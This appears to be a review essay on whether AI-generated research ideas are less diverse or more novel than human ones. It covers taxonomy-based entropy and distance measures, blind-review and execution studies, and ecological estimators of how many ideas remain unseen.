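$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log_2 \frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log_2 \frac{Q_c}{M_c}.$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two pools have identical category shares and 1 when they have no category in common. It measures how much information, in bits, an idea's category gives about which of two equally likely pools it came from.

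Suppose human ideas divide equally among four categories, while 70% of model A's ideas fall in the first category and 10% in each of the others. Model A's entropy is 1.357 bits out of a possible 2, or 0.68 when normalised. Its shares differ from the human shares by 45, 15, 15 and 15 percentage points, so the TVD, which is half their sum, is 0.45. The JSD is about 0.15. The TVD also measures how recognisable the model is. Someone who saw only an idea's category could guess with 72.5% accuracy, which is $(1 + 0.45)/2$, whether a human or model A produced it.

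| Pool | Shares (%) | Categories touched | Normalised entropy | TVD from humans | JSD from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 10, 70, 10, 10 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| A and B together | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Models A and B have the same entropy but concentrate on different categories, and 60% of one model's ideas would have to change category to match the other's distribution. The models are also equally far from the human pool, so only the full list of category shares shows that combining them would help. The share of categories covered is 100% in every case, because a single idea is enough to cover a category.

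Sampling noise alone can produce a sizeable TVD between small pools. Two pools of 50 ideas from the same source, with seven equally common categories, would have an average TVD of about 0.20. With 11,683 ideas in each pool, the average would be about 0.01, so sampling noise can't explain the gaps that Chen, Zhao and Cohan report.

Labelling errors are a bigger concern in a large study because more data doesn't remove them. If a labeller misplaces 10% of model A's ideas at random, the model's entropy rises from 0.68 to 0.76 and its TVD from humans falls to 0.39. Random errors tend to make a gap like this one look smaller. Errors that affect one source more than the other can create a gap or reverse it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can bias results even when labellers largely agree.

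### Human and AI ideas from the same reading

About half of the 11,683 papers came from three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), and the rest came from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. For each paper, Chen, Zhao and Cohan used a model to restate the central idea as a motivation and a method, and to identify the four to eight earlier papers that most directly shaped it. Each of the nine models then used the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to write one idea in the same format.

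| Measure | Human ideas | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging separate literatures as the motivation | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Synthesis as the method | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Entropy of opportunity patterns | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Entropy of method paradigms | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |
| TVD from humans, opportunity patterns | – | 0.348–0.521 |
| TVD from humans, method paradigms | – | 0.211–0.391 |
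| JSD from humans, opportunity patterns | – | 0.128–0.259 |
| JSD from humans, method paradigms | – | 0.070–0.190 |

Models differ from humans in opportunity patterns almost entirely because they propose bridging, or connecting things, more often. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, gives bridging as the motivation in 52.2% of its ideas, 40.1 percentage points more than humans, and its total variation distance (TVD) from humans is 0.400, almost the same as that gap. The other eight models' TVDs also nearly match their excess in bridging.

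Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two models with full published counts, both use all fourteen categories, so they would score 100% on the simplest coverage measure. But even outside bridging, their ideas are less evenly spread than those of humans. If we remove the bridging ideas and recalculate the entropy over the remaining six patterns, humans score about 0.91, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.74 and Qwen3-8B 0.65. Explanation gaps make up more than half of each model's remaining ideas.

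The gap between human and model ideas is about twice as large in machine learning as in the natural sciences. In machine learning, bridging motivates 14.0% of human ideas and 58.7–82.3% of model ideas, compared with 10.2% and 24.3–54.2% for *Nature Communications* papers. All nine models have lower entropy than humans on both axes in both fields, but some differences are small. For example, Gemini-3.1-Pro's method entropy on the *Nature Communications* papers is 0.741, compared with 0.790 for humans.

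AI-generated ideas are not always worse than human ones when judged individually. The labeller also rated each idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified a bottleneck and how generic it was. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 scored slightly better than humans on both, with 2.60 against 2.56 for precision and 0.37 against 0.48 for generic content. Yet bridging still motivated 47% of its ideas, a pattern that a reader judging them one at a time would have little reason to notice.

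### More reading, more thinking and a different prompt

The models saw only abstracts, so they may have resorted to connecting papers, or bridging, because they lacked the detail to criticise them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested this on 1,000 of the papers. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the full text of each earlier paper and wrote their own summaries, which replaced the abstracts. The share of ideas that used bridging rose from 45.6% to 55.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.9% to 52.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lack of access to the full papers therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, though the summaries might have left out details that would have suggested other kinds of ideas.

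They also turned on thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. Qwen3-8B's bridging share rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and its opportunity entropy fell from 0.658 to 0.481. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's opportunity entropy fell less, from 0.683 to 0.620. On *Nature Communications* papers, however, thinking raised the method entropy of both models. Qwen3-8B's ideas became more evenly spread across methods, with entropy rising from 0.635 to 0.657, but less like the human ones, with TVD from humans rising from 0.221 to 0.314. Studies that use other measures disagree on whether reasoning narrows a model's ideas.

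A third test examined whether the prompt's wording encouraged bridging. The original prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and said the motivation should "synthesize the research gap". With more neutral verbs, bridging fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so those words are not the main cause. However, the neutral prompt still gave the model several papers and required one coherent idea based only on them. Connecting the papers is a natural response to that assignment, which the human authors never had, so the test doesn't show how much of the bridging comes from the task itself.

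Training can widen the range of contributions a model proposes. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to choose how adventurously to search the literature, debate and challenge assumptions while writing a proposal. The reward combined novelty, feasibility and relevance. The range of contribution types grew by 14.9% compared with the untrained model, a modest gain.

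### "Integrate" against "replace" and "decouple"

To see what kinds of ideas the models generated within these categories, Chen, Zhao and Cohan had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each idea to one sentence without field-specific detail, then grouped the sentences by main verb. They did this for the human ideas and those from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Main verb | Human ideas | Two models |
|---|---|---|
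| Integrate | 2.35% | 34.2% |
| Unify | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Replace | 9.13% | 0.92% |
| Decouple | 2.33% | 0.21% |

A "replace" idea swaps a faulty component of an existing method for another. A "decouple" idea separates two mechanisms that earlier work had treated as one. Both require judging that something specific is wrong, whereas a model can propose integrating two methods without finding fault with either. This may explain why the models lean towards integration, although the counts alone can't establish the reason.

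The verbs partly reflect the extraction prompt used to prepare the human ideas. It focused on what was innovative about each paper and how it departed from earlier work, which favours words like "replace". The models received no such instruction. "Replace" and "decouple" also account for only 11.5% of human ideas combined, so they are distinctive of the human pool but not typical of it.

The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than they resembled the human idea. For the same reading, the average cosine similarity was 0.83 between the two models' ideas, 0.72 between Qwen3-8B's ideas and the human idea, and 0.78 between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas and the human idea. A shared writing style would raise the similarity between the models, so this is weaker evidence than the category counts.

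Another embedding result seems to conflict with the previous one, but it largely follows from how the earlier papers were chosen. Human ideas were more evenly similar to all of their earlier papers than the models' ideas were, as one might expect of ideas that connect those papers. However, the papers were on the list because they had shaped the human idea.

### How much of the gap survives scrutiny

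The human pool comes from thousands of research teams, whereas each model pool comes from one model with one prompt. A single chemist who always builds instruments would also have low entropy, so the study shows that each model is narrower than the published literature, but not that it is narrower than an individual researcher. Combining the models would not fully close the gap with the literature. Each of the nine gives bridging as the motivation in at least 47.1% of its ideas, so any mixture of them does too. The mixture's TVD from humans would therefore be at least 0.35, and its opportunity entropy at most 0.84, even if the other six patterns were perfectly balanced. The difference between many sources and one therefore can't explain the whole gap, at least for these models and this prompt.

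The human ideas in this comparison are all published. Reviewers may be harder on proposals that only combine two known things, and authors may reframe such proposals before submitting them. If so, bridging would make up more than 12.1% of researchers' first drafts, and the gap between their drafts and the models' would be smaller. The measured gap between the models and published research would still hold, but it isn't evidence about how people brainstorm. Labelling a large set of unpublished human proposals would show whether they contain more bridging.

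The categories could favour the human pool. Chen, Zhao and Cohan merged and split labels after looking at how 150 human papers were distributed across them, which may have evened out the human shares. They also report refining the labels on model ideas, so the effect may be slight. But entropy is very sensitive to where the category boundaries fall. For example, the bridging category covers disconnected literatures, theories, communities, methods and bodies of evidence. If it were split into four subtypes, and humans and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each used all four equally often, the model's opportunity entropy would rise from 0.68 to 0.89 and the human figure would fall from 0.93 to 0.86, so the model would look more diverse.

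The model's bridging ideas may be too similar to spread so evenly, and the frequency of "integrate" suggests some repetition, but the entropy gap still depends on treating all bridging as one kind of idea. Splitting a category can never reduce the TVD, so the claim that models favour different motivations from published papers is more secure than the claim that their ideas are less varied.

The validation of the labeller is weak. The study checked it on the same 150 papers used to refine the categories, so agreement on new papers could be lower. The study also reports only one kappa per axis, without separating human and model ideas, so the labeller could still have scored well overall if it erred mainly on model ideas. It could plausibly mistake stock phrases about bringing approaches together for bridging.

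Labelling error makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain the fourfold difference by itself. If only 12.1% of a model's ideas were really about bridging, the labeller would have to mislabel at least 40% of the rest as bridging to reach 47.1%, while making hardly any such mistakes on human ideas.

GPT-5.4-mini, which labelled the ideas, is also one of the nine models. It doesn't appear to have labelled its own ideas as more human-like, since its opportunity TVD of 0.512 is the second highest. A general bias towards AI writing would matter more for the ratings of precision and generic content. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), all four AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals about a point higher than human ones. Such a bias would make the models' precision ratings too high, so Claude's small lead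 over humans is unreliable.

The choice of labeller can also affect category counts. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that models make different systematic errors, which can change the size and direction of the bias in a later analysis. It would be sensible to repeat the labelling with several models from different companies and take the majority label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), majority voting among models raised agreement with human annotators by an average of 0.07 on a scale similar to kappa. Voting doesn't remove an error that all the models share, so people would still need to label a sample without seeing the models' labels or knowing who wrote each idea.

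### A second taxonomy

Tang and Yang also found that AI ideas were concentrated, using embeddings of 219,655 ideas, and *IdeaTaste* found the same using a much longer list of tags. *IdeaTaste*'s agents search a library of papers up to the end of 2025 instead of being told to build on a handful of supplied papers. Their ideas are compared with human work from 2026. In the most detailed test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1,136 proposals on automated research under each of four set-ups, to match the number of human papers.

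When the agents had no assigned topic, their proposals covered only 34 of the 200 task tags in the human papers. The ten most common tags made up 94% of the proposals' task labels, compared with 44% for the human papers. When each agent had a topic and could consult proposals from an earlier round, the pool covered 155 of the 200 tags. The tags it missed were rare and together made up only 5.5% of human task labels. Yet the pool's TVD from the human papers was still 0.499, so about half of its labels would have to change to match the human shares.

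That wide coverage comes partly from the labelling. Those proposals carried an average of 2.81 task tags each, against 1.71 for human papers, so each proposal had more chances to cover a new tag. The same pool covered combinations of tags less well than single tags. It included 889 of the 2,871 task-method pairs found in the human papers, and the pairs it missed made up half of all pair occurrences in those papers.

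The models' most common method in this test was building benchmarks, which made up 22–27% of method labels in three of the set-ups and 13% in the one with the widest reach, compared with 7% in human papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan would normally count a benchmark as empirical mapping, not synthesis. Both studies therefore find that models concentrate on fewer kinds of research, but the kind they overuse seems to vary with the field and the task. *IdeaTaste* has no tag for bridging as a motivation, so it can't show whether models still favour it when they choose their own reading.

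## Are AI research ideas more novel but less diverse than human ones?

The claim that AI research ideas are more novel but less diverse than human ones goes back to a 2024 study by Si and colleagues. Experts compared AI and human ideas for novelty, but the evidence on diversity was a count of near-duplicates among AI ideas only. Follow-up work has since undercut the novelty finding. Later comparisons with human ideas support the diversity finding, though it may not hold for newer models.

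### The 2024 comparison

Each of the 49 expert writers chose one of seven topics within research on prompting language models, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy. They had ten days to write their proposals and spent 5.5 hours on average. For each writer, the AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supplied an idea on the same topic. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI and human ideas apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

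Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring proposals from 1 to 10. The proposals fell into three groups of 49: human ideas, the AI ideas that the system had ranked highest, and AI ideas that the first author had picked from the same output. Si and colleagues analysed the novelty scores in three ways to check whether a few ideas or lenient reviewers had driven the result.

| What counts as one observation | Human ideas | AI ideas, system's choice | AI ideas, researcher's choice |
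|---|---|---|---|
| A review | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| An idea | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| A reviewer (difference from the human ideas they scored) | – | +0.94 | +0.86 |

The AI ideas scored 0.8 to 1 point higher on novelty, about half the standard deviation of the scores, and the difference is statistically significant in every row. Their feasibility scores were slightly lower (6.34 and 6.44, against 6.61 for the human ideas), but chance could explain that difference.

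Reviewers often disagreed about individual ideas. The study split them into two random halves, had one half pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. This disagreement makes the score of any one idea unreliable, but it doesn't explain the gap between AI and human ideas, because random noise should affect both alike.

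A bigger limitation is that the study compared selected AI ideas with human ideas that were fairly ordinary by their writers' own standards. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system generated thousands of rough ideas per topic and submitted an average of seven. This selection may have given it only a small advantage, because its ranking agreed with the expert reviewers only 53.3% of the time. The study also covered only one narrow area of AI research.

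### A duplicate count without a human pool

The diversity finding comes from an earlier stage of the same system. Of the 4,000 rough ideas it wrote for each topic, only about 200, or 5%, remained after removing near-duplicates at the 0.8 similarity threshold. Si and colleagues concluded that language models lack diversity in idea generation.

The count is good evidence that this system repeated itself, even though its prompt included an instruction not to. But no one did the same count for human ideas, so we can't tell from it whether human ideas are more diverse.

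The study also had too few human ideas for a useful comparison, since duplicate rates depend heavily on pool size and the most popular topic had only 11 human ideas. If the AI ideas on a topic consisted of 200 distinct ideas, each repeated equally often, a random draw of 11 would contain no duplicates about 76% of the time. Real repetition is less even, which would lower that figure, but a sample of 11 from a very repetitive source can still contain no duplicates. A fair test would have needed thousands of human ideas per topic, or about 82 from each of the 49 writers, and at that volume people would surely repeat themselves and each other too.

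The two findings also describe different sets of ideas. Reviewers scored 81 distinct AI proposals, since the two AI groups shared 17, and all 81 were developed from ideas that had survived the duplicate filter. The duplicate count covered 28,000 rough ideas that no expert rated.

### What happened to the novelty advantage

A proposal can sound original but prove ordinary once someone builds it. To test this, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the 2024 study, 19 written by people and 24 by AI. Each researcher picked preferred topics and then received a random idea, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper on the results. Another 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of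 the papers and code.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas: proposal → finished project | AI ideas: proposal → finished project | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas first led the human ideas by 0.87 points on novelty, then trailed them by 0.17. That deficit could easily be due to chance, as could the AI ideas' deficits on the other three scores when each idea counts once. So the study shows that the AI advantage disappeared, but not that human ideas are better.

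Most of the drop occurred because people reviewing a proposal tended to assume that the method would work, while people reviewing a finished project could see that it hadn't, or that it lacked a proper comparison with existing methods. This explains the drop in effectiveness and excitement scores better than the drop in novelty scores, since an idea's resemblance to earlier work doesn't depend on how the experiment went. Disappointing results may have lowered every score, including novelty. Reviewers may also find it easier to recognise an unusual-sounding proposal as a familiar method once it is a working program.

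The execution study checks other explanations for why scores fell further for AI ideas than for human ones. Executors replaced the human evaluators called for in six AI ideas with automatic scoring to save time and money, but AI ideas' scores still fell further when those six were excluded. They spent less time on AI ideas (94 hours, against 113 for human ideas), but reviewers rated the quality of the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally in both groups.

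Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found more direct evidence that some of the novelty was only apparent. They gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals from the 2024 system, four were examples published in the 2024 study, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, which automates research from idea to paper. For 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step or took a significant part from two or three, and the earlier researchers confirmed the overlap. The figure is 36% if it includes cases where those researchers couldn't be reached.

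One of the 2024 examples proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper had used a "weighted adjacency matrix" for the same purpose, and its authors agreed that the methods were the same. Reviewers in the 2024 study had given the proposal an average overall score of 6, above the mean for either group of AI ideas. They did consider earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. But a reviewer who doesn't know the source and isn't looking for it can easily mistake new terms for a new method.

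Automatic checks aren't yet a good substitute. The 2024 system searched for similar papers and discarded about 1% of its proposals as too close to one of them. Gupta and Pruthi tested this kind of check on proposals they had paraphrased from single papers. It caught 51% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% with GPT-4o. When the models were given the source paper, both caught about 89%, so most of the difficulty is in finding it.

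The 24% can't be compared with a human rate, because nobody checked the human proposals for copying in the same way. Human researchers also reinvent existing methods, and experts told to find copying may see it too readily. The earlier papers' authors lowered four of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the 24% takes this into account. The finding shows that high novelty ratings can coexist with copied methods, but it doesn't show that AI ideas are less original than human ones.

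### Better evidence on diversity

Gupta and Pruthi also compared the diversity of AI and human titles, which the duplicate count did not do. For each of 12 topics, they embedded the titles of 100 human papers and up to 100 AI proposals with the encoder used in the 2024 study, then measured how far the titles in each pool lay from the pool's centre. The AI spread averaged 0.76 of the human spread. If the embeddings have length 1, the mean cosine distance between pairs of AI titles was also about 24% smaller than between pairs of human titles.

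The AI proposals had already gone through the duplicate filter, which should have made them look more diverse. On the other hand, titles contain little information about a method, and AI titles follow a formula. For example, "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" and "Adaptive Semantic Masking", both from the 2024 system, address quite different problems. A classifier that only counted words distinguished AI titles from human ones with 94.2% accuracy. Some of the 24% is therefore probably due to style, and some comes from comparing one system with many research groups.

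*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers more models and fields. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and the social sciences. They used a model to extract each paper's research puzzle, some factual background and the authors' hypotheses. They then gave the puzzle and background to 26 language models, which proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The researchers left out arXiv, the main preprint site for computing and mathematics, because its papers are common in training data and a model might have memorized the hypotheses.

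The researchers sent five of the AI hypotheses to each paper's authors for rating. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. The scientists rated only AI hypotheses and knew they were doing so, so their ratings can't show whether human or AI ideas are more novel.

Two AI judges rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them 6.67 and 4.36 out of 9, and DeepSeek R1 scored them 7.30 and 6.20. But the AI judges' ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, so this is weak evidence that AI ideas are more novel.

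Bao and colleagues compared the diversity of hypotheses from seven reasoning models and 19 models that answer without reasoning first. Given the same puzzle, the non-reasoning models proposed more similar hypotheses than any other group did. The researchers also analyzed each model separately. They subtracted the puzzle's embedding from the hypothesis's embedding to get a vector for the direction in which the hypothesis goes beyond the puzzle. They then reduced these vectors to two or three dimensions and measured how much they varied across papers. With one standard reduction method, the spread was 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for the others. Reasoning models also had the larger spread with two other reduction methods and with a second encoder.

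The reasoning models did not differ significantly from the human authors in diversity. The paper's abstract calls them "indistinguishable from human authors in diversity", but a nonsignificant result does not rule out a difference. Bao and colleagues ran equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is too small to matter, for three other null results but not for this one. Reducing several hundred dimensions to two or three also discards most of the detail in which human and AI hypotheses might differ.

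### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

All 26 models, including the reasoning models, fell short of the authors on null hypotheses. Here, a null hypothesis is the authors' actual prediction that an expected effect is absent, not a statistical formality. For example, one study asked how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their hostility towards the opposing party. Its authors predicted no change over six months, because such hostility rests on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that a more mixed feed would reduce hostility, and the reasoning model o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility in weak partisans and increase it in strong ones.

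Authors proposed a null in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed a null, none of the models did. Giving the models the paper's introduction and related work instead of a summary made no consistent difference, and agents that could search the web also rarely proposed nulls.

Rates this low are hard to measure. The classifier that identified nulls was 99.5% accurate in testing, but its 0.5% error rate is about as large as the rates themselves. If it errs equally often on both sources, false positives would make the human and AI rates look more alike, so the true gap could be larger. The human authors also had the advantage of knowing their preliminary results, which no prompt can supply, and may have settled on a null after failing to find an effect.

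A diversity score would hardly reflect this gap, because null hypotheses are so rare that removing all of them from a pool would barely change its overall spread. Embeddings can also fail to capture negation. A model can therefore match human authors on spread while almost never proposing a kind of hypothesis that science needs.

### Is the wider literature narrowing?

Bao and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in nearly 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences, published from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more sharply in medicine. They also embedded the papers and tracked each field's centre and radius (the papers' average distance from the centre). Both centres moved faster after 2022. The radius for medicine grew briefly and then shrank.

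These trends fit the idea that AI is narrowing science, but they are weak evidence that AI is the cause. The study doesn't identify which papers used AI to generate ideas, and many other things changed in the same years. In medical research, for instance, the end of a surge of COVID papers could also move the field's centre and change its radius. Research also often takes a year or more to reach publication, so papers from early 2023 mostly contain ideas that predate ChatGPT.

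A null statement in an abstract can also be a result rather than a hypothesis, and human annotators couldn't reliably tell which. AI editing alone is unlikely to have caused the rise in null statements, because their rate stayed the same when Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts without changing their content.

If AI is contributing to a narrower literature, the cause could be how scientists choose among the models' suggestions, even if those suggestions are varied. In the survey, scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel. A hypothesis's probability of being true also predicted whether they would pursue it about two and a half times as strongly as its novelty did.

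### Does reasoning widen or narrow a model's ideas?

Chen, Zhao and Cohan seem to contradict the result on reasoning models, since both models they tested relied more on bridging separate literatures when thinking mode was on. The two studies agree about models that answer directly. Without thinking mode, the models in the taxonomy study kept reusing the same fashionable concepts. Models wrote two thirds of the ideas in that analysis but 95% of the mentions of multi-omics integration, which combines several kinds of molecular data.

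The studies tested the effect of reasoning differently. Chen, Zhao and Cohan isolated it by switching thinking on and off within the same model, but they did this for only two models. Bao and colleagues compared different models. Their reasoning group included o1, o3 and two agents with web search, while the other group included some very small models, such as Gemma 3 4B. They report that size alone doesn't explain the gap in diversity, but the groups may differ in other ways, so part of the reasoning group's extra diversity could come from something else.

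The metrics also measure different things. Suppose a model answers one puzzle by linking gut bacteria to sleep and another by linking soil chemistry to crop prices. The hypotheses' embeddings will be far apart, and subtracting the puzzles won't remove all of the difference, because each hypothesis adds something specific to its subject. A taxonomy of research moves puts both under bridging. Reasoning could therefore make a model's hypotheses more varied in content but more repetitive in form. Thinking can also improve individual ideas while narrowing the pool. It cut the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that the labeller flagged as superficial combinations from 20.6% to 11.0%, even as the share of bridging ideas rose.

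The difference between the tasks may matter most. In the taxonomy study, a model reads several papers and decides what is missing, and the narrowing is greatest in that decision. Bao and colleagues give the model a puzzle that human authors have already found. The model only has to suggest an answer, so it cannot favor one kind of research gap.

Pooling also explains part of the disagreement. In their first comparison, Bao and colleagues compare hypotheses that different models generated for the same paper, while the taxonomy study calculates entropy for one model at a time. Seven reasoning models could each rely mostly on one approach and still differ as a group. Pooling can't account for Bao and colleagues' second analysis, which also treats models separately, so the metric and the task have to explain the difference there.

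Both results could easily be true, but this explanation is untested because neither study scored the same reasoning-model ideas in both ways. Neither study asked a model for many answers to the same question either, so they measured how a model's ideas vary from one problem to the next. Its ideas may vary differently when someone asks for a hundred on a single problem.

### What the claim gets right and wrong

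In 2024, blind reviewers rated written proposals from one AI system as more novel than human ones. But the advantage vanished when people carried out the ideas, and some of the proposals were existing methods under new names, so "more novel" is a poor description of the ideas themselves. The evidence also concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old.

The claim that AI ideas are less diverse has held up better than the claim that they are more novel, although the often-quoted 5% figure for diversity had no human comparison. Studies using titles, research categories and full embeddings have since found that single models produce narrower pools of ideas than the published literature. The size of the gap is uncertain, and part of it comes from comparing one source with thousands. For reasoning models, whether the pool is narrower at all depends on the measure.

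None of these studies tested whether AI ideas involve a trade-off between novelty and diversity, as the "but" in the question suggests. Testing this would require both expert novelty ratings and diversity measurements for the same pools of human and AI ideas.

The claim also treats AI as a single source, but diversity seems to depend more on the kind of model than on which company made it. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from one company's models were no more alike than hypotheses from different companies' models. Using a second company's model may therefore add little diversity to a pool if both models answer without reasoning.

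## Does generating more ideas cover more of the space?

Adding ideas to a pool can't reduce its coverage, but each new batch usually adds fewer new ideas than the one before. This slowdown is usually called saturation. Suppose a source can produce 200 concepts, all equally likely, where a concept is a group of ideas that count as the same. On average, its first 100 ideas cover about 79 concepts, the next 100 add about 48, and the tenth 100 add fewer than one.

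Real sources saturate more gradually because they produce a few concepts constantly and others only once in a thousand tries. New concepts therefore keep appearing long after most of the output is repetition. Someone deciding whether to pay for another thousand ideas needs an estimate of how many new concepts are still to come.

### Estimates borrowed from ecology

Ecologists have the same problem when they catch some butterflies on an island and want to know how many species they missed. Their estimates rely on the rarest catches. Let $n$ be the number of ideas in a pool, $S$ the number of concepts they fall into, $f_1$ the number of concepts seen exactly once, and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

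$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If we remove each idea from the pool in turn, its concept is missing from the remaining ideas in exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ cases. So $f_1/n$ is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next idea will be a new concept, and $\hat{C}$ estimates the chance that it will be a repeat. This measures coverage of the source's own output, with common concepts counting for more, so a model that writes only about data filtering can have a Good–Turing coverage of 0.99.

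The Chao1 estimator gives a total number of concepts:

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}.$$

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) derives the added term by assuming that every concept appears $\lambda$ times on average, with Poisson variation. Then $f_1/f_0$ is about $\lambda$ and $f_2/f_1$ is about $\lambda/2$, where $f_0$ is the number of concepts not yet seen. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives $f_0 \approx f_1^2/(2f_2)$.

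Suppose 100 ideas fall into 45 concepts, 20 of which appear once and 10 twice. Coverage is $1 - 20/100 = 0.80$, so the next 100 ideas should add at most about 20 new concepts. The estimated total is $45 + 400/20 = 65$ concepts. The first 100 ideas therefore include 69% of the estimated concepts, but those concepts account for 80% of the source's output because the missing ones are rare.

65 is a lower-bound estimate. The formula took $\lambda$ to be 1 in this example, but 100 ideas spread over 65 concepts would average about 1.5 per concept. The concepts therefore can't be equally common, and when some are rarer than others, more go unseen than the formula allows for. The bound holds on average, so the estimate from an unlucky sample can still be too high. Schmitz and Rahmann found that such simple estimators tend to underestimate the total when a sample is only 1% to 5% of a very uneven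 population. *Saved in translation?*, which applies Chao1 to medieval literature, favors a reliable lower bound over an inaccurate estimate of the total.

The figure of 65 estimates what this source would eventually produce under these prompts, so it leaves out any ideas in the field that the source would never produce. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) attach the same condition to their Chao1 estimate of the number of useful prompt fragments their search had missed. Their estimate covers fragments that their own sampling process had not yet drawn, not those that every possible process would miss.

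The estimates are also fragile for three reasons, one of which is mistaken singletons. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* deals with this problem in biology, where a misread gene sequence looks like a rare species. With research ideas, the same error occurs when the labeller fails to match a reworded idea with the original. If five of the 20 singletons in the example were rewordings of common concepts, the estimated total would drop from 65 to 51.

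A lack of repeats is also a problem for these estimates. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that an estimated total based on Good–Turing coverage is undefined when every sample is different. Chao1 has a special formula for pools in which no idea appears exactly twice, but for 100 ideas that are all different it gives about 5,000, a number that depends only on the sample size.

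Finally, both estimators assume that each idea is an independent draw, but many systems show the model its earlier ideas and ask it not to repeat them. This makes repeats rarer and raises the estimated total, even if the source can produce no more concepts than before.

Predicting how many new ideas the next batch will contain is more modest than predicting the total. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) does this for facts such as theorems, using a smoothed version of Good–Turing to estimate how many new ones further queries would produce. It extrapolates from 100,000 queries to a hundred times as many, while in Schmitz and Rahmann's tests, the better extrapolation methods were accurate for samples up to ten times the size of the original. The largest value the estimate can take also depends on a smoothing setting that the analyst chooses.

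### The same brief for students and GPT-4

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, estimated totals for human ideas. They collected 1,368 ideas from students on innovation and product design courses, in five sets of 232 to 311. Raters read lists of about 80 ideas and grouped the ones they considered identical. Two ideas counted as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both grouped them together. By this rule, 87% to 96% of the ideas in each set were unique.

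To estimate the total number of possible ideas, they assumed a source has $T$ equally likely ideas, so $n$ draws contain about $T(1 - e^{-n/T})$ unique ones, and solved for $T$. One set had 290 ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50, of which 271 were unique. The formula gave about 2,100 for this set, with a 95% interval from 1,333 to 3,333, and between 1,100 and 2,700 for the other sets. Allowing some ideas to be more popular than others raised these estimates by 4% to 10%.

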